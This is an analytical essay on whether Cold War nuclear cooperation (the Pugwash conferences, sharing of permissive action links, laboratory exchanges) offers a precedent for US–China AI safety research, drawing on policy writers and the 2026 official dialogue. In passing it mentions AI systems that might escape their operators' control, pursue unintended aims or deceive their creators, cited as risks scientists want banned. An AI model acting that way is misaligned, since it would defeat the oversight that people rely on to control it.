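# Cold War scientific cooperation as a precedent in the US–China AI safety debate

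## The dispute over joint AI safety research and why the Cold War is cited

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence systems, and each government regards AI as critical to its rivalry with the other. Researchers in both countries also study AI safety, meaning how to find out whether a system can do dangerous things, such as help someone design a pathogen or escape its operators' control, and how to prevent it. Whether the two countries should do any of this research together is disputed. People on several sides of the dispute cite the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists and officials discussed nuclear dangers while their governments aimed nuclear weapons at each other. They most often cite three cases: the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met unofficially; the sharing of permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that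 stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation; and the exchanges between the two sides' nuclear weapons laboratories.

### Joint research, shared results and parallel work

Cooperation on safety can take several forms, which people in the debate often conflate. In joint research, scientists from both countries work together on the same problem, for example by designing a single test for dangerous behaviour. Sharing results is less demanding, because each side works alone and then tells the other what it found through publications or briefings. The two countries can also work in parallel, each running its own safety programme for its own reasons, with enough contact to know roughly what the other is doing.

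Forms of cooperation differ mainly in what they expose. Publishing a test reveals only the test, while members of a joint team also see which tools their colleagues use and where they get stuck. Working this closely is risky, but it is also the purpose of a joint team, because some know-how passes only between people who work side by side. Joint work is also useful for research on verification, the technical means of checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, because a government has little reason to rely on a monitoring device that its rival designed alone.

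Daniel Castro argued for the closest form of cooperation in a China Daily article in November 2025. According to a summary by ITIF, the Washington think tank where he works, some failures would cross borders whichever country they began in, such as those involving a model that helps design biological weapons or automates cyberattacks. Castro therefore wants joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. He says none of this requires the two countries to align their laws. Some Chinese specialists want something narrower. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose views appear in AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic. Xiao suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises that rehearse an AI emergency.

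Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes the most developed middle position, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He assumes that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and that each government will make the most important decisions at home, out of self-interest. Contact between them can still help engineers on each side build safer systems and give each government some picture of the other's precautions. Sheehan thinks the second benefit matters because leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none and race harder.

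He proposes that the two sides selectively share what they learn about new threats and about ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. The more sensitive exchanges would go through the government dialogue and the rest through Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. He thinks each side can learn from the other, since American researchers have worked longer on the safety of the most advanced models and Chinese regulators have several years' experience of making companies register and test their models.

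Sheehan admits that a test for a dangerous ability can come close to instructions for building it. He proposes weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Where direct technical exchange looks too risky, the talks can be limited to general approaches to testing. The percentages are illustrative, and Sheehan offers no way to measure either quantity, so officials would have to judge each technique individually and might get some wrong.

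Sheehan wants each government to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the risks, but he does not ask them to trust each other. He argues that a long conversation usually shows whether a delegation has thought hard about a risk, though he concedes that this is weaker than evidence that the other side will act. He also rules out bargaining, and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in return for looser American export controls on chips. His plan, for which he cites no Cold War precedent, combines parallel work with some sharing of results and leaves out joint research.

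### Where the official talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results, though the two sides identified risks that needed more work. That November, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate.

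Formal talks on AI risk then lapsed until May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that it was meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the delegations at the first exchange, in New York on 20 September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The exchange was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

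Within a week both governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Some commentators likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would trigger the channel or what form the notification would take. In a 10 November speech covered by Reuters in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would be a form of results sharing.

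Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention another session of the dialogue, which the governments had promised by the end of November. The presidents are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December. None of the announcements so far provides for joint research.

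### The appeal to history

The usual argument from the Cold War is that the United States and China can cooperate on the dangers of AI because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the dangers of nuclear weapons. The Americans and Soviets were enemies who could destroy each other, but they still worked together to keep those weapons from going off by accident or falling into the wrong hands.

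Writers fill in this outline with different pieces of history. Castro compares his proposals with US–Soviet collaboration on nuclear safety, but ITIF's summary of his article mentions no particular episode. The former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison (2023) are more specific in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. They write that each superpower stood to suffer if rogue actors inside the other's territory obtained a weapon, so both found it in their interest to discuss the risk and describe the practices and technologies they had developed against it. Kissinger and Allison do not say which technologies, or who described them to whom. They draw on the nuclear record as a whole to propose talks between the US and Chinese presidents, informed by an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists on the Track II model.

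Sullivan has a third thing in mind, the arms control treaties, and grants the comparison only "some merit". He lists five differences:

- Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot count algorithms or easily discover all that an algorithm can do.
- The line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, while a single AI model can serve both science and attack.
- AI threatens states through terrorists and through misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, as well as through other states.
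- Competing private companies drive American development.
- Experts disagree widely about how far and how fast AI will advance.

Kissinger and Allison make similar concessions about private companies and software that nobody can count, and add that AI develops too fast for lengthy negotiations. All three conclude that Washington and Beijing should talk anyway. They base this at least as much on the size of the danger as on the Cold War precedent.

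Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote its *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* in May 2024, the week after the Geneva meeting. He complained that many commentators were drawing the nuclear analogy but few seemed to have read much of the history. From his own reading, he concluded that the nuclear balance kept shifting after the Cuban missile crisis, rather than settling into stable deterrence as is commonly supposed, and that serious negotiation on arms limits began only as Soviet forces came close to matching American ones. He also recounts the failed summit of 1960, where, according to the history he follows, Eisenhower's public display of American superiority in spying humiliated Khrushchev and drove him away from détente. Schneider still thinks talks about mutual transparency are worth having. However, his examples come from summits and treaties, so they correct Sullivan's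 version of the analogy more than Castro's.

### What a precedent can prove

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy often say the technologies are too different. Hatz replies that many authors use it in ways that don't require close similarity: they borrow the vocabulary of deterrence, collect warnings from failed policies, or show that statesmen once took radical proposals seriously. Her point helps sort the arguments about joint safety research, where a precedent can serve three different purposes.

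The Cold War precedent can serve as an existence proof, which shows only that rivals can cooperate. One well-documented case is enough, provided the two countries were still rivals at the time and exchanged something of substance. The differences between bombs and software hardly matter for this purpose. But the conclusion is weak, because a single success doesn't show how many attempts failed. Kissinger and Allison use the nuclear record mostly in this way when they write of the "islands of shared interests" that adversaries discovered.

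Someone who treats a precedent as a template needs to know far more: who approved the contacts, what each side handed over or held back, and which conditions made the arrangement work. They must then show that those conditions hold for AI. The differences critics list mainly weaken this use of the precedent. A vague reference to Cold War cooperation is also least useful here, since nobody can copy an arrangement without knowing its details.

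The most ambitious use of the precedent is the causal claim that cooperation made the world safer, and so similar cooperation would make AI safer. Proving this would require an account of what would have happened without the cooperation, and evidence that a meeting or briefing led a government to a decision it would not otherwise have made. Hatz cites two warnings from the works she reviewed. Ord warns that history supplies no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a lesson from the nuclear age rests on a sample of one. The recent talks show how easily such causal claims go wrong. AI Safety China credits the Geneva meeting with producing the statement on nuclear weapons six months later. If Sullivan is right that the statement took more than a year, negotiations had begun before the meeting. The meeting may have helped, but the order of events does not prove that it did.

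### Five questions for each case

How much a Cold War case can teach about AI depends on the conditions under which the cooperation took place.

1. Did both sides want to prevent the same accident? Cooperation is easier when each side would suffer from the other's mistake. Washington and Beijing both worry about terrorists with powerful models, and Xiao adds the danger that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Yet several authors in Hatz's review find no agreement on AI risks comparable to the shock that followed Hiroshima.

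2. Could the participants separate safety from capability? A technique is dual use if it makes a system safer and can also make it more capable or more useful to a military. Sheehan's weighing rule is an attempt to live with such techniques. A subtler problem appears in a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes: investment in safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

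3. Did governments control the technology? Governments led the development of nuclear weapons and could decide for themselves what to disclose. Much of what an American delegation might want to share about AI safety belongs to private companies, which compete with one another as well as with Chinese firms.

4. Could each side protect its sensitive information? A 2024 study by Ding, which Hatz summarises, examined American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing. Ding found that the more complex the technology, the closer the technical cooperation and the greater the trust that sharing it required, because each side risked exposing secrets. Some advocates of dialogue count exposure as a benefit. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities,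 which is also a reason for Beijing to say little.

5. Was the weaker side willing to take part? In 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, attribute the refusal to a belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. Schneider's history also suggests that a country which is behind will put off serious negotiation until it has nearly caught up. Bessent takes the opposite view of China. He told CNBC in May 2026, as Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported, that the American lead is the reason Beijing wants to discuss guardrails. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University attaches a condition that resembles the Soviet objection. In AI Safety China's account of her views, China could exchange incident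 reports and testing methods on equal terms, but it would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone.

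## Pugwash and the scientists' dialogues on AI

People who want scientists, rather than governments, to start the conversation about AI usually cite Pugwash. It grew out of alarm over the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific was far more powerful than expected, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. The next year the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. They warned that the new weapons put humanity's future in doubt and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

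The first meeting took place in July 1957 in the Nova Scotia fishing village of Pugwash. The businessman Cyrus Eaton hosted the meeting on his estate and paid for it. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) recount in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that the scientists set out to influence governments, keep scientists on both sides in touch and educate the public.

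### How the conferences worked

A small Continuing Committee, which American, British and Soviet scientists dominated in the early years, decided whom to invite and what to discuss. Delegates circulated papers in advance and argued over them for three to five days, on the understanding that nobody would reveal who had said what. The committee set aside small rooms for impromptu meetings and arranged banquets, concerts and walks, which gave delegates more chances to talk informally. After each conference it published a statement with general findings. By 1962 the annual meeting had grown to 175 delegates.

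Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, show that the Soviet, Czechoslovak and Chinese governments picked delegates for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Delegates from both blocs took their own country's side in debate, especially during crises. This contradicts the claim by Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash as secretary general until 1973, that the delegates represented "nobody but ourselves".

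Western governments suspected Pugwash of serving Moscow, and some critics still describe its scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The committee broke with Eaton, its first patron, because his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had become an embarrassment. Kraft and Sachse call the idea that scientists could set politics aside a useful myth, because it brought people into the talks and helped keep them there when relations were bad. They think Pugwash's leaders mostly knew this.

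One advantage of state control was that Eastern governments listened to their delegates. Senior Soviet members had direct links to the Kremlin, while Rotblat and his American colleague Eugene Rabinowitch were outsiders at home and had to rely on better-connected friends. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength": scientists in a centralised dictatorship had less freedom to criticise policy but could more easily reach the people who made it.

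After a conference in Moscow in 1960, Washington and London began to see the Pugwash meetings as useful and sent people close to government, among them Henry Kissinger, the American science adviser Jerome Wiesner and his British counterpart Solly Zuckerman. An argument in a scientist's paper could now reach an adviser from the other side, who could pass it on to a minister or a president.

### The argument against missile defences

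The best-documented claim that scientists' dialogues influenced policy concerns missile defence. In the 1960s American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that a system for shooting down incoming missiles would make both countries less safe. Under deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it expects the other to strike back. If one side could destroy most of its rival's missiles in a surprise attack and then shoot down the few launched in reply, the rival could no longer count on retaliating. It would build more missiles so that some would get through, and in a crisis it would be tempted to fire them before it lost them. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

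Chinese experts have since made much the same argument to Americans. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, reports their view that even a limited American defence threatens China, because China plans to retaliate with whatever small force survives a first strike. Roberts, a former Pentagon official, believes China has added enough weapons to stay ahead of American defences and pre-emptive strike forces, which is what one would expect if the argument is right.

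Even a sound argument may have had little influence on the treaty. Evangelista, who studied the Soviet side, credits Pugwash with a role in preparing it, and the German researcher Bernd Kubbig, who also examined the case, calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers". Historians broadly accept that the conferences gave the two blocs a rare place to talk and that governments came to value them, but are less sure that the talks changed particular decisions. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably shifted the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly. Two years later, Kraft and Sachse wrote that both kinds of influence are hard to demonstrate. Members avoided putting anything sensitive on paper, the committee kept only cursory minutes, and many government files on nuclear policy remain secret.

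The military balance could also explain the timing of the 1972 treaty, without any influence from scientists, if Jordan Schneider is right that serious negotiation on arms limits began only as Soviet forces came close to matching American ones. Pugwash also wasn't the only unofficial channel. Before the test ban treaty of 1963, which admirers also credit partly to Pugwash, the American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev.

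Kraft and Sachse suggest judging Pugwash partly by how long it has lasted, since governments would hardly have kept using a worthless forum. But governments can also value a forum for propaganda or intelligence, and people at the time suspected Pugwash of serving both purposes.

### Calls for a Pugwash on AI

In *AI's Pugwash Moment* (2023), Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called for a new Pugwash movement devoted to AI. Slaughter had held a senior post in the US State Department, and Chehadé had held one at ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses. They wanted scientists, philosophers and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. Because scores of proposals already existed, the movement would mostly connect the people behind them and get agreed measures adopted.

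For the design of the new institutions, Slaughter and Chehadé cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for tracking harms and the internet's self-governing bodies as a model for harmonising rules. They take from Pugwash mainly the example of scientists who acted before their governments did, and they do not propose joint safety research. Pugwash has also taken up AI. In its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), secretary general Karen Hallberg compares the present moment with the dawn of the nuclear age.

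Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024), compares Pugwash to the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These meetings bring together Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Gardels edits the magazine *Noema* and co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third meeting, so he is not a neutral observer. He credits Pugwash with influencing the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the missile defence treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, but does not mention historians' doubts about that influence.

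The dialogues began in Britain in 2023 and have mainly produced agreed statements. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by the organisers, the officials were enthusiastic. The scientists gained access to officials more quickly than Rotblat ever did in London, but the officials' enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

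The Venice statement, later in 2024, went into more detail:

- An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and see that states adopt minimum precautions, such as registering models and setting tripwires, signs of danger that trigger a response.
- Developers would have to show their own governments that a system will not cross the red lines. For the most advanced systems they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the chance of harm is low.
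- Independent funds would pay for research on safety and verification, and would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

The scientists in Venice wrote that trusted verification methods had allowed states to make agreements despite geopolitical tension and could do so again.

It is hard to tell what effect the statements have had. The Venice text recommends incident reporting, and in September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. But others had proposed the same thing, and scientists had many other forums in which to argue for it. Jay Kimmel (2026), a former American diplomat, cites in ChinaTalk a count by Concordia AI of twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. Tracing the channel back to Venice presents the same difficulty that historians of the 1972 treaty face.

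### What Pugwash did not do

Pugwash shows that scientists from rival countries can usefully discuss weapons their governments are still building. Delegates exchanged papers and arguments on subjects ranging from test bans to locks for nuclear weapons, which they discussed in 1963. Pugwash is much weaker evidence for shared laboratories, because the delegates did not carry out experiments together.

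Pugwash scientists came closest to joint work in their studies of fallout. Kraft and colleagues describe how scientists shared data and improved the general understanding of the danger to health. Sharing these results was relatively safe because knowing what fallout does to the body doesn't help anyone build a better bomb. Some AI research is similarly safe to share, such as records of the harm that models have done after release. Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share, as Sheehan admits.

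The Venice statement calls for international teams to develop and stress-test verification methods, which is more than Pugwash attempted. The exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories are a better precedent for this work.

### Who can speak for the companies

Gardels sees a split between the scientists who founded AI, who fear it most, and the companies now scaling it up for profit. He argues that only disinterested scientists with inside knowledge of the technology have the moral authority to correct this. The history of Pugwash partly supports his argument, since Rotblat and Rabinowitch worked in radiation biology and biophysics, far from weapons design, and were no less effective as organisers.

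Pugwash became useful to governments when insiders joined it, but many of today's AI insiders work for companies. Kimmel notes that much of the expertise the two governments need is in the leading AI laboratories, as well as in universities and safety organisations. A professor can explain why a system might escape control, but may not know which safeguards a company applied to its latest model or what its internal tests found, and cannot promise that the company will change anything. Advisers in the 1960s were trying to persuade a president whose government owned the weapons. If advisers persuade a president about AI, the government still has to get the companies to comply, by law or by agreement.

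The dialogues have partly bridged this gap. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, took part in Venice, and Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai, was among those who met the scientists in Beijing. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask for public comments before official talks, so companies and researchers can say which safety efforts would fail without the other government's help. This would inform the talks while leaving the decisions to officials.

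### What unofficial talks with China have achieved

American experience with China on nuclear issues is a closer precedent for US–China AI dialogue than Pugwash's Cold War meetings. McKeon and Melamed's *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* describes the two countries as rivals with almost no tradition of negotiating on strategic matters, unlike the United States and Russia. Unofficial contacts have partly filled that gap. Pugwash's *The Sino-US Nuclear Strategic Relationship and International Security* (2019) describes one, a two-day meeting in Shanghai between five American and twenty Chinese participants.

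The longest-running effort that Roberts reviews consisted of 22 meetings on nuclear policy between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. They were Track 1.5 talks, in which serving officials and officers took part in a private capacity alongside academics. The Pentagon spent about $5 million on them and stopped paying in 2019, when Chinese participation was falling and Beijing still refused to open official nuclear talks.

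The American experts learned, among other things, why their country's assurances about missile defence did not reassure Beijing. The United States had kept promising that the system could not stop a large Chinese attack, but the Chinese worried that it could stop a small one. Washington did not change its assurances. The Chinese experts appeared unanimous in advising the Communist Party to accept an American invitation to official talks on strategic stability. The Party declined, even though these experts had the kind of access that Evangelista found among Soviet scientists.

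Roberts nevertheless calls the dialogue a success that exceeded expectations, because its original purpose was only for each side to understand the other. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, calls Roberts's review realistic in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He summarizes it as finding that the talks were valuable because they improved understanding, but limited because they produced no sustained change in policy and did little to reduce mistrust. Better understanding was probably worth the $5 million spent, but people who expect scientists' dialogues to change what governments do about AI should take those limits seriously.

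### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. Each person gave twelve topics for official AI talks two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how much cooperation would reduce serious risks and one for the chance that the talks would make meaningful progress.

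Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the two countries already had an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, the risk that AI helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and the dangers from non-state actors.

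The evidence is limited because only thirteen people took part, all drawn from one man's contacts and their referrals, and none were Chinese officials. Still, the gap between the groups suggests that the mood at scientists' meetings may be a poor guide to the prospects for official talks. The software result also bears on joint research, because Kimmel thinks such work would require close cooperation and not just a statement of principles.

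Kimmel doubts that Cold War arms control is the right parallel. He argues that China is racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and that it is likely to treat AI the same way. Beijing may see proposals to declare computing power or pause training as a covert attempt to hold it back. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) gives his argument some support, estimating China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and projecting that it will reach 1,000 by 2030.

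It is less certain that China wants nuclear parity. In 2020 Roberts judged that China's leaders did not want to match American numbers and that they thought of parity as a secure ability to retaliate, though he already saw the build-up accelerating. Hecker now describes China as moving towards near-peer status. China may be expanding its arsenal to match American numbers or to stay ahead of American missile defences. Either way, it is unlikely to accept limits on its AI while it is behind. It may still talk, as it did in September, and it may share safety methods that do not slow it down.

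Some American policymakers consider talks futile. They say that Beijing will concede little and use long negotiations to stall, that the two sides mean different things by words such as "safety" and "controllable", and that China has broken earlier promises. Kimmel grants much of this. He notes that China suspended several dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and that the Chinese military did not connect a call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon incident.

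He replies that the critics' complaints mostly concern other subjects. He says export controls can stay in the economic talks, and that the two countries will never agree on censorship, so Washington should protect its interests there by other means. Some dangers threaten both countries, and he would address those by starting with easy exchanges of information and working up to technical cooperation.

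The reply shows that there is something to talk about, but not that talks would change what either government does. The nuclear dialogue is discouraging on that point. Chinese participants told Roberts and his colleagues that confidence has to come from the top, and that cooperation between experts can backfire without it. Kimmel also wants Trump and Xi to endorse the talks publicly, to give the officials below them political cover to do the work.

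## Sharing permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons

People who want the United States to help China make its AI systems safer usually cite the permissive action link, a coded lock for nuclear weapons, as a precedent for helping a rival with safety technology. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the locks they were fitting to their own weapons, hoping the Soviets would do the same. The United States later refused similar help to China and Pakistan.

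### How the locks work

The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) largely because it kept nuclear weapons on its allies' bases. Around 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, inspected a German airfield where a nuclear-armed aircraft stood ready to take off with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American safeguard was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

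In May 1962 President Kennedy received a memorandum on options for locking the nuclear weapons in Europe. By June his science adviser Jerome Wiesner, who also attended Pugwash, had a crash programme for the locks. *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (Executive Office of the President, 1962) outlines the programme.

The Category A PAL, an early type, was an electromechanical switch for missile warheads. The crew plugged a portable device into the weapon and entered a four-digit code to arm it. Four digits allow only 10,000 codes, and designers soon saw that a skilled thief might not need the code if he could run a wire around the switch.

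Later designs made the code harder to guess and the lock harder to bypass. A Category F PAL takes a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Engineers also buried the lock deep inside the weapon, so that trying to bypass it leaves the weapon useless until the factory rebuilds it.

This change made PALs much harder to share. Category A is a code-locked switch in the arming circuit, which an engineer can understand from a short description. To copy Category F, the engineer would need to know how the lock fits into the warhead, and explaining that would reveal something about the warhead.

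### What Washington told Moscow

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described PALs in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. Scientists discussed the locks at Pugwash in 1963, and they came up again at a meeting with Soviet participants in Chicago that year.

These contacts gave the Soviet Union the idea of locking its weapons so that the soldiers holding them could not arm them without a code from their superiors. The Americans handed over no hardware. They asked for nothing in return, so there was no treaty to negotiate and nothing to verify.

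Western specialists believe that the Soviet Union had adopted similar locks by the end of the 1960s, but the American briefings may not have been the reason. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of their warheads, and their engineers could have thought of a coded switch without American help. Only Soviet records of the decision could show how much the briefings mattered. The United States had the idea for the locks first but was slow to install them. In 1974 the defense secretary learned that many of its shorter-range weapons still had no PALs, and fitting them took two more years.

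### The case against helping

Some of the objections to sharing PALs have come up again in the debate over AI. The political scientist Peter Feaver has set out one of them, which is that a government with better locks may deploy its weapons in riskier ways. A weapon that nobody can fire without permission is easier to move out of a guarded depot, hand to a forward unit or keep ready for launch. The arsenal as a whole may therefore become more dangerous, even though each weapon is safer.

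American commanders resisted permissive action links for years, but came to accept them because the locks let them spread their weapons out in a crisis and still keep control of them. Dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy. This can reduce the danger, since a country that expects its weapons to survive has less reason to fire them early. But dispersal also puts more weapons in places where someone might steal or mishandle them.

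Another objection was that explaining the lock in detail might expose American designs. Any help for an enemy's nuclear forces also carried a political risk, because it might look like giving away secrets. McNaughton's use of a public speech limited both risks, since it could include only what Washington was willing to make public. For the same reason, the speech could not have conveyed a design as intricate as Category F.

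### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in his 2024 study *Keep Your Enemies Safer* why the United States shared such technology with some countries and not others. He used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases: the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. In all four, Washington had reason to want the other country's weapons under better control.

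Ding's answer depends on how complex the technology was. Two governments can share a simple device by describing it, without close contact between their scientists. A complex device involves tacit knowledge, which written specifications do not convey, so experts from the two countries have to work through it together. Ding argues that earlier joint work builds the trust this requires and teaches each side what it can safely discuss.

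Both dealings with Moscow fit this account. In 1962 the lock was simple enough to explain in a speech. By the 1990s PALs were far more complex, but American and Russian weapons scientists were working together and could discuss warhead security under a formal agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. American and Chinese weapons scientists had no comparable record of cooperation when China sought help, and Washington refused the request.

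Pakistan received roughly $100 million of simpler aid, including night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material, but no PALs. The United States was reluctant to share them, and Pakistan was reluctant to accept them because its officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden "kill switch" that could disable their weapons. They had some reason to worry, because the features that protect an advanced PAL from a thief also make it hard for its new owner to inspect.

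Feaver's objection also contributed to Washington's refusal. Karson Elmgren writes in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) that American policymakers feared better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. If so, one reason for the refusal had nothing to do with trust between scientists.

### Agnew's errand from Lop Nur

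Hecker describes an earlier Chinese request that complicates Ding's explanation. In the early 1980s, after leaving Los Alamos, Agnew visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and asked him many questions about American weapons, though he says he told them very little. He agreed to take their request for help with PALs to Washington, but Energy Department officials refused, telling him that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

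The officials' reason is odd, because the treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping countries without nuclear weapons acquire them, but counts any country that exploded a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear power, and China did so in 1964. The treaty also forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and a cautious lawyer might have thought that sharing a lock came too close to that. The legal argument against helping Pakistan is stronger, because Pakistan first tested a bomb in 1998 and so does not count as a nuclear power under the treaty.

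Ding's theory could still explain the refusal in Hecker's account. The Energy Department may have distrusted China and cited the treaty because a legal reason was easier to give. At the time, scientists from the two countries were exchanging visits in physics and energy research, but contact between their weapons programmes had barely begun, so a refusal would be expected under Ding's theory too. But if the officials meant what they said, more joint work between scientists would not have changed the answer. The story comes from Agnew's recollection, and Hecker does not describe the department's internal reasoning.

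Ding's study makes it hard to choose between these explanations because it has only four cases, and the same government made the decision in each. Political relations and technical contact also tend to improve and worsen together. When American and Russian scientists worked closely in the 1990s, their governments were no longer enemies, and the political thaw might have led to sharing anyway. Politics could also interrupt contact directly, as when the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 delayed a visit to Lop Nur by the head of the Los Alamos weapons programme.

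China and Pakistan are the most useful cases for Ding because Washington refused to share the locks even though the usual political reasons for sharing were present. These cases support his claim that a shared interest in safety is not enough. They are weaker evidence that a lack of scientific contact prevented sharing, since law, Pakistani suspicion and fear that sharing would raise the weapons' readiness could each have prevented it.

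### Calls for a PAL for AI

Jason Matheny, the founding director of a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created. A chapter of its 2021 final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, develops the comparison for weapons that use AI. The commission wanted the Pentagon and the Energy Department to fund research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming such weapons. It added that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China if appropriate.

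In a note, the commission cites PALs as the precedent but dates the sharing to the 1970s, about a decade too late. Like Elmgren, it writes that the United States shared "the technology" with the Soviet Union, which could lead readers to think Moscow received a device.

In the same note, the commission wrote that it was not sure AI has any equivalent of a PAL, meaning something that would reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without also making the weapon much better at fighting. A PAL does not increase a bomb's yield or a missile's accuracy, but a system that recognises when an autonomous weapon has misidentified its target might also help the weapon find the right one. The commission added that if an equivalent did appear, the United States would have to consider cooperation case by case.

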